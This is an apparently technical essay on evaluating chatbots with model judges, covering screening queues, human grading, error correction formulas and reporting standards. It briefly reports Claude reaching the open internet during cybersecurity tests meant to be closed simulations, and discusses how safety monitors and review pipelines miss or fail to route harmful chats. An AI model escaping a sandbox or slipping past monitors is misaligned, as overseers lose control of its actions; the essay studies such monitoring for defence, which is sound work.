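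Netflix uses a similar system for the one-line explanations that tell viewers why they might like a film. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of a Netflix blog post, describes a trial with hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. A model judge passes or fails each explanation and gives a reason, which another model can use to rewrite the explanation. Netflix discards explanations that remain doubtful.

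People regrade about 300 explanations a week. If the judge's verdicts have drifted from theirs, the team revises the rubric, and a person must approve the change before it takes effect. During tuning, another model checks whether the judge rejected an explanation for the same reason the human graders did. This is useful because a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may fail on the next batch.

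A weekly sample of 300 can reveal a general drift, but about three in four such samples would contain no example of a fault that affects one explanation in 1,000.

Adding more model judges is a weak substitute for human grades. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that correcting judges with five human-labelled datasets cut the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

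### The judge screens and people decide

Screening suits rare, serious failures in more text than people could read. Staff see the judge's false alarms but not the harmful replies it misses, so they are more likely to ask for a more lenient judge than a stricter one. Unless someone also checks replies that the judge passes, a screening system tends to become too lenient.

Known failures provide one such check. Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be closed simulations. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a search that catches four out of four could still miss up to 53%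 of such cases. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble an incident the search missed.

Flagged chats also have to reach a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous chats on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. No reviewer received the flagged chats. An evaluator can guard against this by regularly sending a known harmful example through the live system and checking that it arrives in the review queue.

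#### MagicSchool's 21 judges

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and chatbots for students. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the 21 model judges that check the tools' output. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, giving unearned praise or stopping mid-sentence. The judges' flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. The judges don't block replies, and a separate system alerts teachers when a student types something worrying.

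False alarms had overwhelmed the analysts. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the judges had flagged over six months, it could not confirm 94% of them. The team then made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** Most judges now grade a reply up to three, four or five times, and the reply enters the main queue only if it fails every time. The system stops at the first pass, so most replies still need only one run. It records split verdicts at a lower priority.
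- **A model for each judge.** The team chose between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for each kind of failure. Sonnet was usually better on tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on mathematics and structure.
- **Softer rubrics.** The judge for flattery used to fail any reply with three phrases of excessive praise in a short span, even if the reply also corrected the student's work. It now needs at least five, and the praise must crowd out the teaching.

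The team tested the old and new judges on 2,482 invented requests designed to be difficult, with replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that are real failures, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%, so an analyst would read about two flags to find one real failure, down from about 167.

The gain is smaller for the failures that matter most. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were cut-off or malformed replies, many of which an ordinary program could detect. Only 13 of the remaining 58 flags were right, a precision of 22%. About 61% of the original flags came from two judges, one for shallow explanations and one for writing that sounded like AI. Flags from the four judges for critical failures, such as those involving student safety, fell from about 103 to 10.

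The comparison has other limits. The team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the old flags but checked all the new ones by hand, which may explain part of the rise in confirmed failures. It also tuned the judges on the same requests it used to report the results. Five other judges, which check whether a chatbot followed its instructions, still flagged too many replies and are not among the 21.

The team built a second set of 570 severe cases to check that the more lenient judges still caught serious failures. The new judges caught all of them, while some of the old ones had caught as few as 73%. The set also helped the team reject bad rubrics, including one that passed a chatbot's reply to a distressed student even though the reply dealt only with the schoolwork.

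All 570 cases were synthetic, and the team kept only obvious failures. For most kinds of failure, it also dropped cases on which people and model judges disagreed, which removed the cases that a judge was most likely to get wrong. Each judge was tested on only 12 to 79 cases. Even for failures this obvious, a perfect score on 79 cases is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 95.4%, and a perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with a rate as low as 73.5%.

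The repeated runs make the less obvious failures a bigger concern. If a judge flags a particular reply with probability $p$ on each run, the reply reaches the main queue with probability $p^k$ after $k$ runs.

| Chance of a flag on one run | Chance of reaching the queue, 3 runs | Chance of reaching the queue, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

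The rule nearly eliminates false alarms that vary from run to run and still catches almost all blatant failures. But MagicSchool's judge for student safety needs three runs to agree, so a veiled cry for help that it recognises nine times out of ten would reach the main queue only 73% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for a queue that guides product changes, but warn against using the rule for front-line moderation. There, a single "unsafe" verdict should be enough to send a reply to a human reviewer.

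MagicSchool used to include real chats in its test set but stopped because true failures were too rare to be informative. It relies on users to report new kinds of failure. Students may not recognise a harmful reply, so analysts should also read a small random sample of real replies that every judge passed.

#### Claude's self-assessment

An evaluator with more flags than its staff can review needs to know which to read first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ranks conversations for review. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction prompting Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's assessment covers whether the user may be asking for something harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little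 extra computation because the model's processing of the conversation is still stored in memory.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model-based classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

These percentages measure agreement between two models. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 78% of those. Self-assessment then catches at least 62% of all harmful conversations. It could catch as many as 82%, but only if it also catches everything the classifier missed. If the two models tend to miss the same conversations, the figure will be close to 62%. People would have to label a random sample of conversations to find the true figure.

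A false-positive rate of 1% can produce a long review queue. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a model judge that catches 78% of harmful conversations would correctly flag 780 out of a million and wrongly flag 9,990. Staff would then read about 14 flagged conversations to find each harmful one, so the priority score is at least as important as the flag.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that Anthropic trained Claude for this task on labels from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. Grouping helps because isolated false alarms are common, but a cluster of flags from the same account is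 less likely to be chance. Anthropic doesn't use the verdicts to block conversations, since attackers would notice which messages were blocked and rephrase them. In a test, blocking lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%.

### People grade everything and the judge looks for slips

When the set is small and every grade matters, people should grade all of it and use the model judge to find their mistakes. This applies to expert-labelled replies that an evaluator will use to test other judges, and to the final safety check before a release. People grade first, the judge grades separately, and a second person reviews every reply where the two grades differ.

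Suppose a person and a model judge each give the right yes-or-no grade 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 18% of replies and are both wrong on 1%. If a second person grades only the disputed replies and is right on 90% of them, the share of wrong grades falls from 10% to 2.8%.

The saving disappears if the person and the judge make the same mistakes. When both overlook a drug interaction, they agree, and nobody looks at the reply again. A second person should therefore also regrade some of the replies they agree on.

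Using the judge this way also makes the final grades unsuitable for testing that judge. The second person only corrects grades that differ from the judge's, so every correction moves the set closer to the judge's grades. The evaluator should keep the original human grades and use those to measure agreement with the judge.

### People alone

For some criteria, no model judge is good enough to help. One example is how promising a research proposal is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experienced researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. With only 92 pairs, the model's 60% may be due to chance.

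The researchers reached 77% agreement after discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. Baig and colleagues also kept only the labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence. The figure therefore applies to the clearer choices, and people would probably agree less on an ordinary set of proposals.

People should also grade without a model when the aim is to learn how readers react to a joke or a tone of voice, or when nobody has yet tested a model judge on the criterion. But if the staff can read only 250 of 10,000 replies, they will miss any problems in the other 9,750, and no other grader will catch their mistakes on the 250 they read.

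### Protecting the human graders' judgement

All four arrangements depend on people who pay attention and form their own opinions. Several things can prevent this.

People who rarely see a failure become worse at noticing one. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading is a different task, but an analyst who expects 166 false alarms for every real failure has the same reason to stop looking closely.

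Short sessions and changes of task help graders stay attentive. The evaluator should also plant known failures among the ordinary replies, which makes failures less rare and measures how many the graders catch. Giving each grader a few replies twice, once early in a session and once late, shows whether their standard slips as they tire.

Grading for safety can mean reading about abuse and suicide for hours. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said that such work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. A model judge reduces how much of this material people must read, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out, but people still have to handle some of it. At MagicSchool, commercial models refused to write realistic test cases about self-harm, abuse and domestic violence, so the team wrote them by hand, with help from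 an open model.

Graders should know what the work involves before they accept it, be able to skip an item without losing pay, and have limited hours and access to counselling. The evaluator can let the model judge decide blatant cases and send only the doubtful ones to people. Giving graders a model's summary instead of the full text would further reduce their exposure to harmful material, but they would miss whatever the summary left out.

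A person who sees the judge's verdict first may simply approve it. Software can easily encourage this, as Husain (2026) describes in *Claude's new auto eval tool*. Husain and a colleague tried a new Anthropic tool on conversations with an assistant that rents out flats. The tool proposed a failure to look for before they had read any conversations. It later showed them how many cases had received each label and asked whether they would have scored any differently, without giving them enough information to answer. A reviewer in that position can do little except agree, though this was a trial by two people and didn't measure deference.

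Husain recommends reading the data before choosing what to grade, labelling each conversation on the same screen that displays it, and having each judge check for only one failure. The software should also hide the judge's verdict until the person has entered a grade. When a judge screens replies for human review, reviewers know that it flagged everything in their queue, so the queue should also include a random, unmarked sample of replies the judge passed. Reviewers then have to decide for themselves, and they may find harms the judge missed.

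Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it. Graders may be less tempted because grading takes less writing, but models have since become better and easier to use.

Grades that human graders copy from a model are especially harmful when the evaluator uses them to test a judge. Suppose a judge agrees with genuine human grades on 75% of replies and with another model's grades on 95%. If 40% of the "human" grades come from that other model, the judge's measured agreement rises to 83%, and the evaluator would overestimate how often it agrees with people.

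Paying online workers for the time a task takes reduces their incentive to copy answers from a model, and the instructions should explicitly forbid copying. Blocking copy and paste and checking for impossibly fast answers will catch only careless offenders. A stronger check is to have a few people grade the same replies under supervision. If the model judge agrees much better with the online workers than with the supervised graders, the workers may be using a model.

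### When to test the judge again

A test result applies to one version of the judge, which can change without the evaluator doing anything. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to a judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day. The team had to spend time establishing that the chatbots had not become worse.

Evaluators should therefore keep the judge on one exact model version where the supplier allows it, and save a set of old replies with human grades. When a new version arrives, they should run both versions on this set and the severe-failure set. Because the replies are the same, any change in scores comes from the judge. Evaluators need the human grades to tell whether the new version is better, worse or just stricter.

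A new version of the chatbot also calls for a new test of the judge, because judges grade some models' replies more accurately than others'. Suppose 4% of the replies from both an old and a new chatbot are harmful, but the judge catches 90% of the old one's harmful replies and only 75% of the new one's. Ignoring false alarms, the measured failure rates would be 3.6% and 3.0%, so the new chatbot would look safer when it isn't. MagicSchool's test has a gap because its products use several models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the ordinary test replies. The same model also judges 12 of the 21 kinds of failure.

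Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) stresses that a claim that one model is safer than its predecessor is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. This covers both users who ask for something harmful and users who ask an innocent question that carries a risk, such as the right dose of a drug. A model judge can be good at grading replies to the first group and poor at grading replies to the second, because a polite question about painkillers doesn't sound dangerous. The replies used to test a judge should include both kinds, and the severity of each failure should be recorded.

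A model judge needs a new test for each new group of users and after any edit to the policy in its prompt. Each new language also needs its own test with native speakers.

Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises. It has three parts:

1. Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
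2. Compare its grades with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
3. Give each criterion to a separate judge, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Have at least two different models grade the same output, and investigate when they begin to diverge.

This advice is sound for most criteria, but for a safety-critical one the evaluator must also measure sensitivity. Google suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. This works if only one of the models has declined, but judges that miss the same problems will continue to agree.

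Other tests also need no human grades, so an evaluator can run them every day. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that human grades carry biases of their own, and they built a set of tests called SAGE that checks a judge for consistency. For example, a judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Failing such a test is a good reason to call in human graders, but passing proves little, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

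Even if nobody changes the judge, the chatbot or the policy, an old test can stop being a good guide. *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) discusses whether companies like Spotify can rely on such grades and skip A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of real users. They can do so only if better grades reliably lead to better results with users, and this link can change over time and is easy to misjudge. In Schultzberg's example, noise made the grades appear to explain only 24% of the variation in live results, when the true figure was 60%. A company that relies on a judge should therefore keep running some live tests, with enough users in each to limit the noise.

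If a judge fails its new test, the evaluator should go back to the last version that passed. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, people have to take over the safety-critical decisions until a replacement passes, even if this delays the next chatbot's release.

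## Estimating failure rates and reporting conclusions

A model judge that has passed its tests still makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. A judge can identify the better of two writing styles despite fairly frequent errors, but even rare errors can make its estimate of a failure rate several times too high.

### The same judge on style and on safety

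Suppose readers prefer chatbot A's style to chatbot B's in 55% of comparisons. A model judge picks the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons, whichever chatbot should have won. Its measured win rate for A combines the wins it gets right with the losses it gets wrong:

$$0.55 \times 0.80 + 0.45 \times 0.20 = 0.53$$

The judge understates A's lead, but A still comes out ahead. The main drawback is that a smaller measured lead takes more comparisons to confirm. A measured 53% is clearly above 50% only after about 1,070 comparisons, while a measured 55% needs about 385. Judge grades are cheap, so collecting more is rarely a problem.

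A still ranks above B because the judge errs at the same rate in both directions. If B writes longer answers and the judge favours length, the judge might be wrong in 25% of the comparisons A should win and 15% of those B should win. The overall error rate would hardly change, but A's measured win rate would fall to 48%.

Now suppose the same judge grades 10,000 of A's replies for safety, and 1% of them are unsafe. The judge is more accurate on this criterion, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

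| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The measured failure rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flags are correct. As with attack success rates, false alarms on the many safe replies outnumber the real failures.

### Correcting the measured rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe replies, $p$ the share the judge flags, $Se$ its sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The flags consist of correctly flagged unsafe replies and wrongly flagged safe ones:

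$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp) = \theta\,(Se+Sp-1) + (1-Sp)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. In the example, it gives 0.0085 divided by 0.85, or 1%, which is the true rate.

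The result depends heavily on the specificity, which the evaluator has to estimate from human labels:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | −0.2%, which is impossible |
| 0.95 | 1.0% |
| 0.96 | 2.2% |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity more than doubles the corrected rate. Sensitivity matters much less here, since assuming 0.80 instead of 0.90 changes the corrected rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

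In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two model judges checked 5,089 test images for wrong labels. After correction for the judges' errors, the estimated share of wrong labels ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which set of images was used to measure the judges' error rates. The estimate was 48% when those error rates were measured against human labels.

Lee and colleagues therefore give the corrected rate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Its variance is approximately

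$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of replies the judge grades, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe replies that people have labelled. Having the judge grade more replies shrinks only the first term.

Suppose people label 1,000 random replies and find 990 safe and 10 unsafe. Applying the formula to 10,000 judge grades then gives a corrected rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 2.7%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity. The human labels alone give a more precise estimate, with an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%.

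Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used alone. If the judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe replies, the condition is easy to calculate:

| Judge's accuracy on both kinds of reply | True failure rates at which the corrected judge is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1.04% to 98.96% |

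At a failure rate of 1%, even a judge that is right 99% of the time is slightly worse than human labels alone. The formula works best for rates near 50%, such as win rates between similar chatbots. But when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, none was accurate enough to beat human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 and others came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

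### Comparing two chatbots

False alarms can also reverse a safety ranking. Suppose 2% of chatbot B's replies are unsafe, twice A's rate. But B's style causes fewer false alarms, so the judge's specificity on B's replies is 0.97, while its sensitivity is still 0.90. The judge flags 4.7% of B's replies (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03), so B looks safer than A.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
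| True failure rate | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Measured rate | 5.85% | 4.74% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 1.0% | −0.3% |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Grading more replies would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. Correcting both rates with error rates measured on A is no better, because it counts some of B's real failures as false alarms.

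*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions. The questions had an answer key, so Fiedler knew the true scores. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
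| Judge's raw grades | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a real lead into a deficit of 33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the new interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to be useful. It was so wide because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, so the formula divided every error by 0.09.

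Fiedler recommends calculating this denominator for each model and checking whether the two differ. That check would have caught the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead, although the models were practically tied. An evaluator therefore needs human labels for every chatbot in the comparison, and more labels when the scores are close.

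*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output. This could help if a judge raises more false alarms on stories than on short answers, but each kind then needs enough human labels of its own.

### Auditing the replies the judge passed

If staff read all 585 flagged replies, they can discard the false alarms and confirm the 90 real failures. They still won't know how many of the 9,415 passed replies are unsafe. To find out, they need an audit sample, a set of replies drawn at random for human grading regardless of the judge's verdict. A sample of about 212 replies would include 200 that the judge passed.

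If people find nothing wrong with those 200, up to about 1.5% of the passed replies could still be unsafe at 95% confidence, by the same formula as for a perfect score on a severe-failure set. That is about 140 of the 9,415. Adding the 90 confirmed failures gives an overall failure rate between 0.9% and 2.3%. In the example, 10 of the passed replies are actually unsafe, and a sample of 200 would miss all of them about 81% of the time.

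To show that fewer than 0.1% of passed replies are unsafe, people must grade about 3,000 of them and find no failures. At one minute per reply, that takes 50 hours. If they find one failure, they need about 4,700 grades in total to support the same claim.

The system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. In the example, 0.106% of passed replies are unsafe, so a sample of 3,000 passed replies from a long run would have only a 4% chance of containing no unsafe ones. If the rate were 0.01%, the chance would be about 74%.

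Human graders' false alarms matter too when failures are rare. If a grader catches every unsafe reply but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, a true failure rate of 1% is measured as almost 2%. A second person should therefore check every reply the first one flagged, which adds little work because there are few of them.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many judge grades with a few human ones. It estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating sensitivity from specificity:

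1. Calculate the share of all replies that the judge flags, which is 5.85% in the example.
2. Have people grade a random sample. Suppose they find 1.0% unsafe, and the judge flags 5.8% of the same replies.
3. Subtract the difference of 4.8 points from 5.85%, which leaves 1.05%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method is more precise than the correction formula in large samples. But when failures are rare, it can still be worse than ignoring the judge, because the estimate of the judge's error is itself noisy.

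A refinement called PPI++ solves this by choosing how much weight, $\lambda$, to give the judge. The estimate is the human failure rate plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's flag rate on all replies and its flag rate on the human-graded sample. When $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate is just the human failure rate. In the safety example, the best weight is about 0.15, so the estimate is 1.0% plus 0.15 × 0.05 points, or about 1.01%.

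The next table applies the variance formulas to the style and safety examples. It shows how many randomly sampled replies or comparisons people would have to grade, even with unlimited grades from the model judge.

| Method | Style: win rate to within 5 points | Safety: failure rate to within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 680 | 10,200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 310 | 7,400 |
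| Human grades alone | 380 | 1,500 |
| PPI++ | 240 | 1,300 |

The model judge reduces human grading work by more than a third for style but only about an eighth for safety, even though it is more accurate on safety.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that no unbiased method of this kind can do better than PPI++ on yes-or-no grades. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones, each human label can do the work of at most

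$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. In the style example this is about 1.56, and in the safety example about 1.15.

They also proved that the factor is never above 2 if the judge's rate of agreement with the correct grades is no higher than the success rate of the model it grades. This is often true when a new chatbot is more capable than the judge, but it can also be true when failures are rare. The safety judge is right on 95% of replies and the chatbot is safe on 99%, so the limit applies. It would stop applying only if the judge made mistakes on fewer than 1% of replies.

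In tests on exam questions and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor was usually below 2 and often far below. The exceptions came when leading models judged a much weaker one. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, as it may be when the judge has a drug's leaflet and the chatbot doesn't.

The limit also assumes that people label a random sample, so it doesn't cover screening, where staff read the flagged replies first.

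A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with them 85% of the time, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench, it could overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15, so without further assumptions its ranking is certain only for models more than 30 points apart. This is the worst case, but leading models often differ by only a few points.

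#### When the human-labelled set is different

Evaluators often add known failures to the human-labelled set so that they can measure sensitivity. This makes estimates from prediction-powered inference badly wrong. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the judge's measured rate is 5.85%. If half the labelled set is unsafe, people flag 50% of it and the judge flags 47.5%. The method would add the 2.5-point difference to the judge's measured rate, raising the estimate to 8.35%.

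Lee and colleagues point out that the correction formula still works in this case because it uses the judge's error rates on safe and unsafe replies separately. But those rates must be the same in the calibration set as in ordinary use. If the evaluator fills the calibration set with harmless replies that look dangerous, the judge's specificity will be lower there than in ordinary use, and the corrected failure rate will be too low.

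*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) tries to avoid human labels by comparing several imperfect graders. In its simulations, the method removed most of the bias, while uncorrected labels gave biased results even when each grader was quite accurate. But the method requires the graders' errors to be independent after adjusting for features such as the difficulty of the text. Safety judges can make the same mistakes, so this assumption is risky without some human grades to check it.

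### Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit

A company may need to show only that a chatbot's failure rate is below some limit, such as 2%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this that uses a small human-labelled set and many judge grades. The test treats the chatbot as unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise.

The test first converts the limit into the flag rate that the judge would produce for a chatbot exactly at the limit. With a limit $\alpha$ of 2% and the judge from the example, this is

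$$\alpha' = (1-Sp) + \alpha\,(Se+Sp-1) = 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.85 = 6.7\%$$

It then lowers this figure to allow for chance, including the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a chatbot, the cutoff is

$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \alpha^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}}$$

With 10,000 judge grades and 1,000 random human labels, the cutoff is about 5.5%. The judge flags 5.85% of A's replies, so A fails the test even though its true failure rate is half the limit. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 6.3% and A would pass. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap".

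The 1,000 human labels would be enough on their own to conclude that the chatbot's failure rate is below the 2% limit. They contain 10 failures, and a chatbot at the limit would have 10 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Feng and colleagues give a condition for when using the judge improves on this direct test with human labels. In this example, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.6% to meet it.

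They set the limit at 25% in their simulations, where a good judge helps much more. They also warn that the test's approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and very small human-labelled sets. The stated 5% risk is approximate, and the example has only 10 unsafe replies for estimating sensitivity. For a limit of 1% or less, it is usually better to count failures in a human-graded sample and calculate an exact interval.

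As with a replacement test, the evaluator must choose the judge and its prompt on different data from those used for certification.

### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Researchers also use model labels to test whether two groups of texts differ. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

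Researchers ran each statistical test once with human labels and again with labels from each model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels produced a significant difference that the human labels didn't show, or hid or reversed one that the human labels did show. The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for random labels.

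These figures average two kinds of error. With labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, 26% of the hypotheses without a real difference appeared to have one. Among those with a real difference, the labels missed it in 32% and reversed it in 4%. The models are now outdated, and the errors include tiny changes that moved a result across the usual significance threshold. But results far from the threshold were sometimes wrong too.

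Accurate labels reduced the risk but didn't remove it. On one task, labels with an accuracy score (F1) of 96% still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Errors can affect one group more than the other, as they did with the two chatbots, and create a false difference between them. For the same reason, passing a replacement test does not show that a judge's grades will lead to the right conclusion.

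Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels used alone gave false differences in about 10% of cases, while uncorrected model labels gave them in 30 to 38%. Statistical corrections could reduce false differences to about the intended 5%, but raised the share of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%, because a small sample misses many real differences.

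The choice of model and prompt also lets researchers cheat. By picking the right combination, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and reverse 68% of the real differences. A reader who sees only the chosen combination can't detect this. Researchers should choose the judge, prompt and comparison before seeing the results, and report every combination they try.

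### When the ranking holds but the scores don't

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 to analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) graded the analyses. The table gives average scores out of 5 for how thoroughly the analyses covered the legal steps.

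| Prompt | Law students | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Steps drawn from the court's own guide | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Steps written by a legal expert | 4.45 | 4.13 |

Each judge ranked the prompts in the same order as the students. But the judges' scores for individual analyses had rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average scores. Raina and colleagues conclude that "reliability is not validity" because the judges agreed better with one another (alpha 0.41) than the students did (0.09).

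Agreement on the order of the three prompts is modest evidence, because there are only six possible orders. The low correlations are partly due to the students, who gave nearly all their grades near the top of the scale and rarely agreed on the finer differences. If their alpha of 0.09 is a fair measure of how reliable one student is, even a perfect judge could be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of three students' grades.

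The judges differ more clearly in how high they score. On conciseness, DeepSeek gave the three prompts average scores from 4.4 to 4.9, while Claude gave them 3.2 to 4.0. A company that required a score of at least 4.2 would accept all three prompts if it used DeepSeek and none if it used Claude. If the judges agree on the ranking, the company can use it to choose a prompt, but it needs human grades to set a pass mark.

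### What a report should state

Readers need enough detail to tell which kind of conclusion the evidence supports. For each criterion, a report should state:

- whether the claim concerns a ranking, a failure rate or a limit, and how the evaluator chose the replies it covers;
- the exact version of the judge, its full prompt and policy, the threshold for a flag, the number of runs, and every other setup the evaluator tried;
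- who the human graders were, how many graded each reply, whether they could see the judge's verdict, and how well they agreed;
- the number of safe and unsafe replies that the judge flagged and passed in the human-labelled set, separately for each chatbot, with intervals for sensitivity and specificity;
- the raw rate beside any corrected rate, the method of correction, and whether the error rates came from the same chatbot and the same kind of replies;
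- what each confidence interval covers, since an interval based only on the number of judge grades leaves out the judge's own errors;
- how many of the passed replies people read, how many were unsafe, and the highest failure rate compatible with that result;
- the judge's results on the severe-failure set, including the number of cases and where they came from.

If these figures show that the judge is weak, the report should make a weaker claim. Fiedler warns against switching to whichever method gives the most favourable answer.

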